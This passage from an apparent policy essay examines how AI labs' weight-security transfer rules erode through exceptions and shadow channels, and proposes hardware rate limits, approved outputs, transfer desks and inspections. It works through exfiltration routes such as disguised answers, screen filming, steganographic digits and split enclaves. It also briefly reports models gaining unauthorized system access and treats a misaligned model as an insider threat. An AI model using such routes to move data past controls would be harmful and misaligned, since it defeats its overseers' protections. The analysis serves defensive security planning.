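Formal exceptions are the most likely result for five of the twelve tasks. Los Alamos granted exceptions while nearly the whole laboratory was shut, so an AI lab in the middle of its most expensive training run will probably grant them too. The people responsible for a stalled run are senior, and they can tell the security chief exactly how much each idle hour costs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, however, write that at the highest level of protection for research ideas, strict constraints "are not open to exceptions", even when systems are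 down.

The experts consulted, whether they wanted strong security or stressed its expense, agreed that it was expensive and that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth it in a given organization. People inside a lab will probably have the same argument each time someone requests an exception.

Fine-tuning is the only task for which a shadow channel seems the most likely result. A team tired of waiting for signatures could get one very flexible scoring program signed and put the real logic in its settings. Each step would look like good engineering, and the team might not think of it as a workaround. After a few months, unreviewed code would be entering the enclave every day through the signed program's settings.

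The estimate for outside evaluation is the least certain. OpenAI says it intends to involve external organizations as its safety rules develop, and a government could require access. Without such a requirement, evaluators can't offer a lab much in return for the trouble of admitting them, and the lab can easily have its own staff do the testing instead.

Shadow channels could also appear in tasks where they are not the main result. The author estimates an 85% chance that the lab will have at least one shadow channel for results or code by the end of the first year, and a 70% chance that it will formally relax an important rule within two years. The most likely changes are a higher outbound limit, a narrower definition of covered models, or permission for some interactive coding.

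### Why weights are less likely to leak than results

Suppose a team sets up a script that sends out transcripts disguised as ordinary answers, using only 5% of the outbound limit to avoid notice. If the model is one terabyte and the limit is set so that sending the weights would take at least a year, the script could send about 34 million tokens a day, or 12 billion a year, which is a large collection for a rival who wants to train an imitation. Sending the weights with the same script would take 20 years, or 600 days if the lab had set the limit for 30 days instead of a year.

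Researchers also have less reason to send weights this way. They constantly need results on their own screens, but they seldom have a legitimate use for a complete copy of a covered model outside its enclave. When they do, sending it out slowly in disguised answers would be very impractical. The author estimates about a 1% chance that a shadow channel will carry a whole covered model through the outbound limit in the first year, provided that the hardware works and the lab does not raise the limit.

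Results and code that slip out of an enclave would usually end up on the wider SL5 Network, which has more users and weaker controls but is still cut off from the internet. A thief would still need to get them out of the building, which may not be very hard for small files. Thiergart said in her talk that a Google engineer had walked out with more than 500 documents about chip design.

The encrypted drive is a more plausible way to lose a whole model, because it bypasses the hardware limit. After fifty uneventful deliveries, a courier might keep a drive overnight because the other site had closed, or an engineer might hold on to a copy in case the next transfer failed. Nevo lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways attackers get around a security system. The author estimates a 10% chance that, in the first year, at least one drive holding a covered checkpoint will end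 up somewhere the rules do not allow. Most such drives would probably be found, but the lab could not be sure whether anyone had copied them.

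## Designs that reduce the need to cross the boundary

In the pressure model, a transfer rule causes less trouble when people cross the boundary less often or wait less each time. A lab can do both by changing how its researchers work. Los Alamos tried this in 2008 in its Applied Physics (X) Division, where Wen Ho Lee had copied weapons codes onto tapes.

### The Los Alamos glove box

Douglas argued in *Classified Medialess Computing in the Applied Physics Division* that it was not enough for the division's secure desktops to have no disks. Someone could still attach a disk, start the machine from a rescue CD or plug their own device into the office's network port. Technicians had been going door to door to block ports.

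Douglas was one of four people who did most of the work on a replacement. They treated every office as hostile and moved as much of the risk as possible into the server room. Each user would get a Sun Ray, a terminal that cost about $500, had no disk and displayed a session running on a server. The servers would stand in heavy locked racks inside a vault. Opening a rack would take two people, so a dishonest administrator would need an accomplice. Douglas called this a "glove box", after the sealed cabinets with built-in gloves that laboratory workers use to handle dangerous materials. Scientists could work on the data all day but would find it very hard to take it away.

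The division committed $2.0 million to the system for about 400 people, or $5,000 each. This paid for 600 terminals, more than 100 servers, a new network and several months of on-site engineering help. The same money could have bought each person a high-end workstation instead.

The team also wanted users to prefer the new system. One terminal could replace separate computers for different operating systems, and a smart card let people resume their session at another desk. The manufacturer recommended 20 users per processor core, but the team allowed only two. Long calculations could run on the servers overnight.

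The terminals were too slow for high-resolution video and advanced 3D graphics, although Sun promised a faster model. The team was still working on a solution for Mac users.

Several kinds of transfer still needed removable media:

- recovering data from old disks
- exchanging data with collaborators at other sites
- reaching groups at Los Alamos that were not on the secure network
- moving data between classification levels

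The design therefore removed most everyday uses of disks but not the exchanges with other organizations, which Pantex and Livermore had missed most during the 2004 stoppage.

About a year later, the team planned to add a firewall around the offices and printer rooms, and software to flag odd behavior such as heavy printing or working after hours. It hoped to limit data theft to "video camera" speed, so that a thief could do no better than film the screen. This is a sensible goal for protecting large collections of data, but RAND warns that an AI lab's research insights can leak through a screen.

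Filming a screen could be fast enough to steal a model. If an intruder made a screen show 30 coded patterns a second, each holding 30 kB, a camera could record a one-terabyte model in about 13 days. A lab that copied the Los Alamos design would therefore have to apply its outbound limit to screens outside the enclave. A limit of 32 kB per second for the whole company would let those screens show text and simple charts but not smooth video. Terminals in the enclave's rooms would avoid the limit, and the draft already bans cameras there.

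Douglas presented a plan with some early test results. The last part of the talk lists expected benefits but includes no measurements of productivity, transfers or violations.

### Analysis tools inside the enclave

The SL5 draft prohibits interactive coding in an enclave but does not rule out interactive software. A lab could test and sign an analysis program once, then let researchers use it to pick a layer of the model, filter the text and plot the results in different ways without writing new code. This would help most with exploring a covered model's internals, one of the tasks the draft severely obstructs. It would also help people search evaluation transcripts.

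Civilian systems such as OpenSAFELY and the one described in SafeInsights' *Implementation Guide* already keep researchers away from the raw data. In February 2026 Anthropic listed a broader possible pilot, in which all work with its models, including internal research and training, would go through programming interfaces instead of the raw weights. A fine-tuning team would then submit examples and settings without handling the model's files. In April the company chose to start with two other projects.

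Every program in an enclave gives an intruder something to exploit, and Thiergart and colleagues want only the minimum necessary software there. Useful tools also tend to gain features. Researchers will ask for custom formulas, then for a way to repeat a step, and because each addition is harder to refuse than a whole notebook, the plotting tool may eventually become one.

**Summarizing data before it leaves** makes these tools much more useful to people outside. Interpretability researchers often look for features, which are patterns in a model's activations that correspond to a concept, and then read the passages where each feature is strongest. Twenty 100-token passages for each of 10,000 features come to 80 MB of text. At 32 kB per second, transferring that text would take about 42 minutes, while transferring the activations behind it would take 12 days.

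The risk is mainly to the research. A list of the strongest examples omits the weak and contradictory ones, so a researcher may become confident in a wrong explanation. It would help if the researcher could then ask for a random sample.

If a lab moved activations to a separate area without any weights and allowed notebooks there, that area would need nearly as much protection as the enclave. The link to it would have to be fast, and a link that could carry three 33 GB activation files a day could also carry a one-terabyte model in about ten days.

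### Stand-in models outside

A stand-in used to debug code doesn't need to be trained. Engineers can make a file of random numbers with the same layout as the covered model's weights and use it outside the enclave to find crashes, memory shortages and incompatible files. A thief would learn the model's design from the file but would not have a working model. However, running the stand-in would take as much computing hardware as running the real model.

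Safety experiments and outside evaluations need a stand-in with trained weights. A smaller model trained with the same methods and data should resemble the covered model more than an unrelated model would. Training the small model to imitate the covered model's answers might give an even closer match, but Thiergart and colleagues fear, among other things, that a rival would use stolen outputs in the same way. A better stand-in will also be more attractive to thieves, and it will sit on the wider SL5 Network, where protection is weaker.

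Researchers also need to know how far they can trust the substitute. A lab could repeat a random selection of experiments on the covered model and record how often the substitute had given the same result. If the results matched in 18 of 20 tests of a monitoring system but only 9 of 20 tests for deception, the lab could use the substitute for the monitoring work but would have to keep the deception work in the enclave.

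### Faster code signing

If testing and signing a program took ten minutes instead of two hours, an engineer who spends half an hour on each fix could make 60 attempts in a 40-hour week instead of 16. An AI agent that needs five minutes per attempt could make 160 instead of 19. Faster testing and signing would help with debugging, fine-tuning that uses new scoring code, and installing outside software.

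Getting down to ten minutes requires software to do most of the checking. In May 2025 Anthropic required cryptographic signatures on changes to code repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure. To avoid slowing its engineers, it had Claude help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, and small updates to changes people had already approved. The company wrote that its measures did not significantly slow engineering, but it gave no figures.

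Attackers will try to fool an automated reviewer. The SL5 draft mentions code written to compromise AI-based review and treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider. A lab should therefore be wary of letting a covered model approve code for its own enclave.

One compromise is to limit fast signing to programs that calculate something and record the result in a standard form, and to have people read any code that touches storage, the network or the handling of weights. Reviewers would still have to watch for attacks composed of several small changes.

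### Approved types of output

Reviewers can work faster if they know what a file should look like. In requirements dating from 2006, the US Defense Security Service told contractors to use standard file types when taking less sensitive information off a classified system, and to have a "Knowledgeable User" review the information comprehensively.

An AI lab could approve some types of output in advance, such as training loss, test scores, charts with a fixed number of points and ordinary model answers. Software would check each file's format and size and release it immediately if it passed. Outside evaluators could agree on a list of approved outputs with the lab before they arrived, so the lab would have less opportunity to withhold an awkward result.

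A table of test scores can have the correct format and still hide other data in its digits. Rounding each 64-bit score to three digits reduces the data it can carry from 64 bits to about ten, and adds little burden for researchers.

Model answers are harder to check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) describes a prototype that tests whether an output came from a particular set of weights. The company built it to detect tampering with its models, but a similar check at the boundary might catch a file disguised as an answer, since the model would be unlikely to have written it. An attacker could still hide a little data by choosing between equally plausible words.

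### A standing transfer service

Some files will always have to cross the boundary. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has a permanent service for moving files between its unclassified and classified networks, and staff request access to it with the form *File Interchange Service (FIS)* (2025).

Sending a file in is easy. According to Livermore Computing, the laboratory's computing center, any user can get permission, and the account never expires. The file crosses a one-way link and usually arrives within 10 to 15 minutes. The older method, in which operators carry tapes between the networks, generally takes up to four hours.

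Sending a file out is deliberately harder, and most users are not allowed to do it. Those who need to must say what kinds of files they will send, get approval from the head of their division or department, and renew that approval every year. For each transfer, the user puts the file in a folder and finds a reviewer from the pool assigned to their group. Under Livermore Computing's instructions, the reviewer moves the file to an area the user cannot reach, so that no one can swap it after the check. A second reviewer must also approve the transfer. If both approve, the file leaves by tape, which takes another one to two hours. Otherwise, the system deletes and overwrites it.

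An AI lab could copy much of this for importing software and releasing short reports. Yearly renewal would also deal with old exceptions that nobody remembers granting. But Livermore's normal review process accepts only text, not binary files, and images and films go through a special one. A checkpoint is a binary file that no reviewer can read, so the lab would need a separate desk for encrypted drives, with staff who sign out each drive, confirm its arrival and witness its erasure.

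Such a desk should prevent improvised deliveries. It would also make moving weights easier, so people would probably do it more often, and every shipment is another chance to lose a copy.

The service also depends on having enough reviewers. An older guide, Livermore Computing's *File Interchange Service (FIS) Manual*, said outbound transfers would become available to each part of the laboratory as it refilled its pool of reviewers and revised its policy. A research team without a reviewer would have a strong reason to move files another way. None of these guides reports how long users wait for a review or how often they avoid the service.

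### Allowing short bursts

A token bucket is one way to allow bursts. A simpler limiter would let 2.7 GB out each day at any speed, then block outgoing transfers until midnight. Moving a one-terabyte model out would still take a year.

A lab could also let unused allowance accumulate over a weekend. If the limiter can save up at most *B* bytes and adds new allowance at a rate of *r*, then

most data that can leave in time *t* = *B* + *r* × *t*

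Saving a week's allowance would let 19 GB leave at once, enough for more than half of the activation file in the example. It would help a thief steal the whole model only about a week sooner.

Smaller files become easier to steal. With only a daily limit, a thief who had an hour before staff reacted could take all 2.7 GB, rather than the 114 MB that could be moved in an hour at the average rate. Capping bursts at ten times the average rate would reduce the possible theft to about 1.1 GB, and the 2 GB of evaluation transcripts would still transfer in under two hours.

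One busy team could use up everyone's allowance, so the lab would also need a quota for each team. Software can handle these quotas. Managers can freely give an urgent project more, because other teams would get less and the total amount of data that leaves wouldn't increase.

### The debugging session again

In the earlier debugging example, an engineer asked three questions and tried three fixes, with a two-hour wait for each program. Suppose the lab now has a signed tool in the enclave that can answer two of the questions. Suppose the lab's training program also has settings for two of the fixes, skipping a batch of data and lowering the learning rate. Then only one question and one fix need new code.

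| Design | Crossings | Programs to sign | Wait for signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft as written | 12 | 6 | 12 hours |
| With the tool and settings | 12 | 2 | 4 hours |
| Also with a terminal inside the enclave | 2 | 2 | 4 hours |
| Also with ten-minute signing | 2 | 2 | 20 minutes |

The terminal avoids ten crossings because the engineer's requests and results stay inside, and only the two new programs come in. It doesn't reduce waiting, because the results are so small that the outbound limit never delayed them.

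If the fault were too unfamiliar for the tool and settings to help, all six programs would need signatures, but at ten minutes each that would take only an hour. Fast signing is the most dependable improvement for this task because it doesn't require anyone to predict the fault. The three restarts might still need two-person approval.

All of these waiting times are assumptions. Better figures could come from the prototype Anthropic built to test work under extreme security. In October 2026 the company said it had begun putting the necessary controls into its real systems, but it did not say how much they had reduced productivity.

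### Why a hardware limit lasts longer than a rule

A manager can waive a written rule for one team by e-mail, but to raise a hardware limit, someone has to change a device in a guarded room, and the change applies to everyone who uses that link. Small, quiet exceptions are therefore almost impossible. The limit also applies to AI agents and to people who don't know about it.

The Los Alamos team used a software setting to restrict its terminals to devices such as keyboards and mice, but security testers found that a user with administrator privileges could trivially defeat it. The planned firewall would have enforced the restriction from outside the terminal, where that user could not turn it off. The US government text that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce similarly says that hardware gives "greater strength of mechanism" than software. They apply this principle to separating AI chips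 from their host computers, but it is also a good reason to limit outbound data in hardware.

Anthropic's experience shows that more flexible controls quickly accumulate exceptions. When Anthropic announced its new security standard in May 2025, its list of remaining work already included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Such exceptions are normal for a large company, and Anthropic was keeping track of them.

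Flexibility can also be useful. Douglas wanted the Los Alamos system to let staff "grant exceptions as needed". A lab can allow some flexibility and still enforce a firm limit by letting managers adjust the software quotas while the hardware keeps the total fixed.

A hardware limit does nothing about encrypted drives, a forgotten backup outside the enclave or a copy on a partner's servers.

Extra copies of the weights inside the boundary can also weaken a limit on outbound data. Suppose the limit is set so that copying out the full weights would take a year. Engineers often store weights at lower precision to save memory, and a thief could copy out a version half the size in six months. If four enclaves hold the same model and each has its own one-year limit, a thief who gets into all of them can take a quarter of the weights from each and finish in about three months. To prevent this, the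 lab would have to divide one allowance among the four.

The limit may also be too high from the start. When a lab first installs one, nobody wants to interrupt research, so the easy choice is to set it at the busiest day's traffic plus a margin. Researchers then never need an exception, and the limit appears to be working well. But even a 10-megabit Ethernet link, slow by modern standards, can carry a terabyte in just over nine days, about 40 times faster than the one-year limit. Lowering the limit later means taking away capacity that people have built their work around, so a lab would do better to start with a low limit and make researchers argue for more.

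The draft also calls for regular exfiltration tests, in which staff try to get data out. At a steady 32 kB per second, a harmless one-gigabyte file should take almost nine hours to leave. If it arrives much sooner, the lab has set the limit wrongly or there is another way out that it didn't know about.

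## Who grants exceptions, and what rewards compliance

Even with a hardware limit, a lab will have to grant exceptions to its other transfer rules, such as those on encrypted drives, code signing and interactive coding. An exception lets someone with an unusual need meet it legitimately and leaves the rule intact for everyone else. But exceptions can accumulate until the rule applies to hardly anyone.

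### How exceptions accumulate

Suppose a lab grants ten exceptions a month. If they never expire, it will have 120 after a year and 240 after two. If each one lasts three months, the total levels off at 30, because ten old exceptions lapse every month as the lab grants ten new ones:

live exceptions = exceptions granted per month × months each one lasts

Expiry dates are much less effective if teams can renew their exceptions. The last column of the table assumes that teams renew 80% of them each time.

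| Time since the rule began | No expiry | Three-month limit, no renewals | Three-month limit, 80% renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 months | 60 | 30 | 54 |
| 1 year | 120 | 30 | 89 |
| 2 years | 240 | 30 | 125 |

With renewals, the total eventually levels off at 150 exceptions. The security office would then make 50 decisions a month instead of ten, and 40 of them would be renewals. Someone facing 40 familiar requests will probably approve most of them with little scrutiny. A lab can counter this by making renewal harder than the first approval, for instance by sending renewals to someone more senior who asks what the team has done to stop needing the exception.

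A cap on live exceptions forces teams to compare their needs. With a three-month limit on each exception, a cap of 20 leaves room for fewer than seven new ones a month, so a team may have to persuade another to give one up. Teams will respond by asking for one broad exception instead of five narrow ones, so the lab should also track how many people and how much data each exception covers.

Repeated requests usually mean that the approved routes lack something people need. If six of the ten monthly requests are for the same kind of chart, the lab could add that chart to its approved outputs. That would leave four requests a month and about 12 live exceptions. The change would relax the rule, but openly and with checks designed for that chart. If nobody would defend the change as a permanent rule, the lab should ask why it keeps approving the requests.

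### Who approves, and what they record

A research manager usually shares the deadline of the person asking for an exception, and a security officer may not know whether the experiment needs the data. It makes sense to require approval from both research and security, with neither approver reporting to the other.

In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for controlling access to model weights. Nobody would have standing high-privilege access. Staff would get temporary access with the fewest permissions they needed, after giving a justification, confirming their identity with a hardware device and getting an employee's approval. The plans did not limit how long access could last or how many people could have it at once.

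Larger exceptions required approval from senior executives. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025, if a required safeguard was not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. They had to share their plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. This process is sensible for rare, important decisions, but far too slow for a researcher who needs a file the same day.

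The record of an exception should include who and which data it covers, why it is needed, when it ends and what will protect the data in the meantime. That protection is easy to neglect. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The company had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for testing, a reasonable exception, but someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment, so the models could reach the internet. An approver can guard against this by having someone test the substitute protection before the exception begins.

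A register doesn't help with exemptions that nobody records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this gap in filtering was still open when the company published its first risk report in February 2026. Anthropic later wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. The commentary in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions a classifier gap, presumably this one, that the company had overlooked for eleven months. An expiry date would have forced someone to review the exemption, but only if someone had recorded it.

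### What people gain by following the rules

Researchers have deadlines, and their promotions depend mostly on results. Someone who borrows a colleague's exception can show a result sooner than someone who waits for approval. A lab can reduce this pressure by scheduling time for approvals and by giving as much credit for building a good approved tool as for publishing a result.

In 2025 Anthropic expected its security standard to require 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks (150 to 300 people at a company of 3,000). That could provide enough reviewers and toolmakers to shorten the queue, but researchers would still have the same deadlines. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that labs survey staff widely on how stricter security would affect the work they want to do, then design the rules around the answers. That seems wise, although the essay gives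 no example of a lab where it has worked.

Security staff, by contrast, have an incentive to delay exceptions. Someone who approves an exception that leads to a leak may lose their job, but someone who sits on a request for a week rarely suffers for it. If a request waits two days and holds up five people, the company loses ten working days, but none of that loss is charged to the security office's budget. The approver's safest response is to ask for more information, and after a few such delays researchers will appeal to the approver's boss or stop requesting exceptions.

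The office that grants exceptions could aim to decide 90% of requests within four hours and show everyone its actual times, so that delays are visible. Overdue requests should go to someone more senior. If they were approved automatically, anyone could get an exception by asking when the office was busy. The lab also needs to accept responsibility for bad outcomes when the approver followed the process. Otherwise, approvers will meet the target by refusing requests faster.

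The evidence for such targets is indirect. In the multinational that Kirlappos and colleagues studied, slow support and access procedures led some employees to find their own solutions. Faster decisions would presumably have prevented some of that, but the researchers didn't test a target.

**Leaders** can get exceptions that nobody else could, sometimes without asking. If a research director keeps a notebook open in the enclave, the rest of the team will conclude that the ban is negotiable. Leaders can also dismiss warnings about the rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Sending the board a separate list of exceptions held by executives would take almost no effort, and it would at least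 make executives explain themselves to people who can overrule them.

Harsh penalties make people hide violations, as employees at Los Alamos told Baker and Hamilton. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, lets staff report possible violations anonymously and choose who receives the report. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation, and its board gets quarterly updates that include unsubstantiated reports. In March 2026 the company also announced a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

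These protections mainly help people who report someone else. A researcher who wants to own up to a shadow channel needs to know what will happen next, and the only promise in the policy is "appropriate and proportional corrective action". A lab could go further by not punishing anyone who promptly reports their own workaround, unless they had tried to steal something. Baker and Hamilton had no figures on how many more reports such an amnesty would bring.

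Contractors need a way to report problems too. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic about contractors who had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The Next Web reports that this access remained possible for several weeks.

### When the written rule changes

A company can also remove the need for exceptions by rewriting the rule. In the best-documented example, Anthropic amended its security standard in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop.

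The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defined it by access, not skill. A basic insider has no access to systems that process weights, while a sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request it temporarily. Each exception that gives more employees access therefore moves them out of the group the standard is supposed to stop.

Anthropic explained the change in its changelog. The standard applied to models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or similar weapons. The company thought large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft, and that the few employees capable of stealing one added little to the risk. For models that could automate junior research work, it was more worried about sabotage by the AI itself.

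The argument about those dangers is coherent, but it barely covers rival companies or foreign governments, which might want the weights for other reasons and might recruit an employee to get them.

Critics were more concerned about who counted as an insider. The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, but Anthropic's models also run in Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers. If executives at those companies counted as insiders because they could get to the machines, the promise would not cover theft by some of the people with the strongest motive. One critic thought this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would have guessed 50 to 100.

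Anthropic's staff replied that the company had made no exceptions for cloud deployments and that its partners did not have thousands of people with authorized access to weights. One employee understood the standard to cover partners' staff who could reach the machines but weren't authorized to access the weights. The employee had asked around and still wasn't sure why the footnote referred to access to *systems* instead of weights. An auditor checking exceptions against this rule would have had the same difficulty.

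The current policy makes more ambitious recommendations but less definite commitments. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required at least protection against theft by states for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The July 2026 version has a similar threshold, but it recommends, rather than requires, security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry. It also recommends controls that would stop malicious insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own.

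Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of AI development, and use AI to search those logs for suspicious behavior by employees and models. It also promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, and GovAI emphasizes that the rewrite did not lower any of these. Anthropic still listed the July version as current on December 2, 2026.

One new provision resembles a public exceptions log. When a risk report describes a protection, Anthropic must either keep it in place or track and report noteworthy deviations, including temporary ones. The company decides what is noteworthy and can redact the details. In the May 2025 policy, however, Anthropic said it would periodically release information about internal reports of possible violations. It now says it "may" give public notice of a confirmed violation that involves a material safety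 risk.

Anthropic describes its goals for future improvements as "not hard commitments", although it says it will try not to weaken them just because it is missing them. The archive in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of each past goal, so outsiders can check whether it has weakened any. On October 6, 2026, for example, the company met a goal for testing its own safeguards almost three months early.

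Some people felt misled by the shift toward conditional promises. A commenter on the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had never described the earlier policy as depending on what other companies did. Yet a footnote in the policy's May 2025 version said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Employees who put up with a strict rule because they think it is unconditional may be less patient with it once they learn that it has conditions.

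### What other labs promise

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra security during development for models that have reached, or that the company expects to reach, its "Critical" level of capability, even if it never releases them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes this as unusual among the labs, but points out that the framework is vague about what the extra measures are and when they would start. Some internal models might also never undergo the tests that would identify them as critical. A rule this vague needs few exceptions, because almost any security measures could comply with it.

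Google, Meta and xAI joined OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia in signing a two-page White House accord on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls on models during training and use
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors who receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems

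The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino's account mentions dangerous capabilities, alignment and models that hack other systems, but not the theft of weights. Still, its structure would suit rules on moving weights, because it gives people other than the security chief a reason to ask how many exceptions are in force.

### Outside pressure

Competition doesn't always make labs relax their rules. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Johnson describes a delayed release, while SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model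 Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes delayed training. Either would be expensive. But the person who imposed the delay can also end it, so it is weak evidence of what would happen under a less willing leader.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the job market can raise standards. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers. He is describing his own company's influence, and his theory is harder to apply to weight security. Recruits may admire strict rules and still prefer a job where they can use a notebook, and customers have little say over a covered model that the lab never sells.

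Insurers could charge a lab more if it had 120 open exceptions than if it had 30. But to set the price, they would need to know how often exceptions lead to theft, which is hard to measure because a lab may never find out that someone copied its model. Much of the harm from a stolen model would also fall on people other than the lab and its insurer. Insurance might encourage basic precautions against ordinary criminals, but it is unlikely to sustain an SL5 enclave.

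A law could bind every competitor at once, which would remove the main excuse for relaxing a rule. Apart from state laws such as the one that takes effect in Illinois in January 2027, the United States has relied mostly on voluntary measures. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary prerelease review of frontier models (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). Amodei wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing, auditing, and evaluators who work inside the labs with employee-like access. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators.

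Inspectors could also make conditional promises more useful. Anthropic says that if it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models can make a strong case for safety, it will match their overall risk reduction. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether that condition is met. An inspector who visited several labs could supply that information without revealing how each one protects its weights.

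### Would inspection just produce paperwork?

The objection has some force. *Challenger* launched after NASA's managers had completed every required review. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review of whether it followed its procedures, not whether they worked. Separate external reviews examine the reasoning in its risk reports. Anthropic must arrange one if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits important information.

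Existing security standards also fit AI labs poorly. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that widely used standards don't adequately cover checkpoint storage in data centers that train frontier models, and that many rely on kinds of traffic inspection that are impractical between AI chips. Labs therefore have to treat their facilities like ordinary data centers or improvise controls that auditors have no consistent way to assess. A lab could pass a conventional audit with poorly protected checkpoints. The paper recommends adapting existing standards to AI instead of starting again, and treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system.

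But written reports can reveal real problems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he was skeptical of the company's risk reports until they disclosed alarming facts that it did not have to publish. His new view depends on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst. Visits can help check whether a report leaves out problems. The auditors who went to the NSA found unfinished work that the agency had reported as complete.

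An inspector of transfer rules could check a random sample of exceptions instead of reading everything. Suppose a lab has 120 live exceptions and 12 are no longer needed. An inspector who picks 20 at random and checks each one properly has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 12. To look for shadow channels, which are not on the list of exceptions, the inspector could ask researchers privately how they get their results out and then try to send a harmless file the same way.
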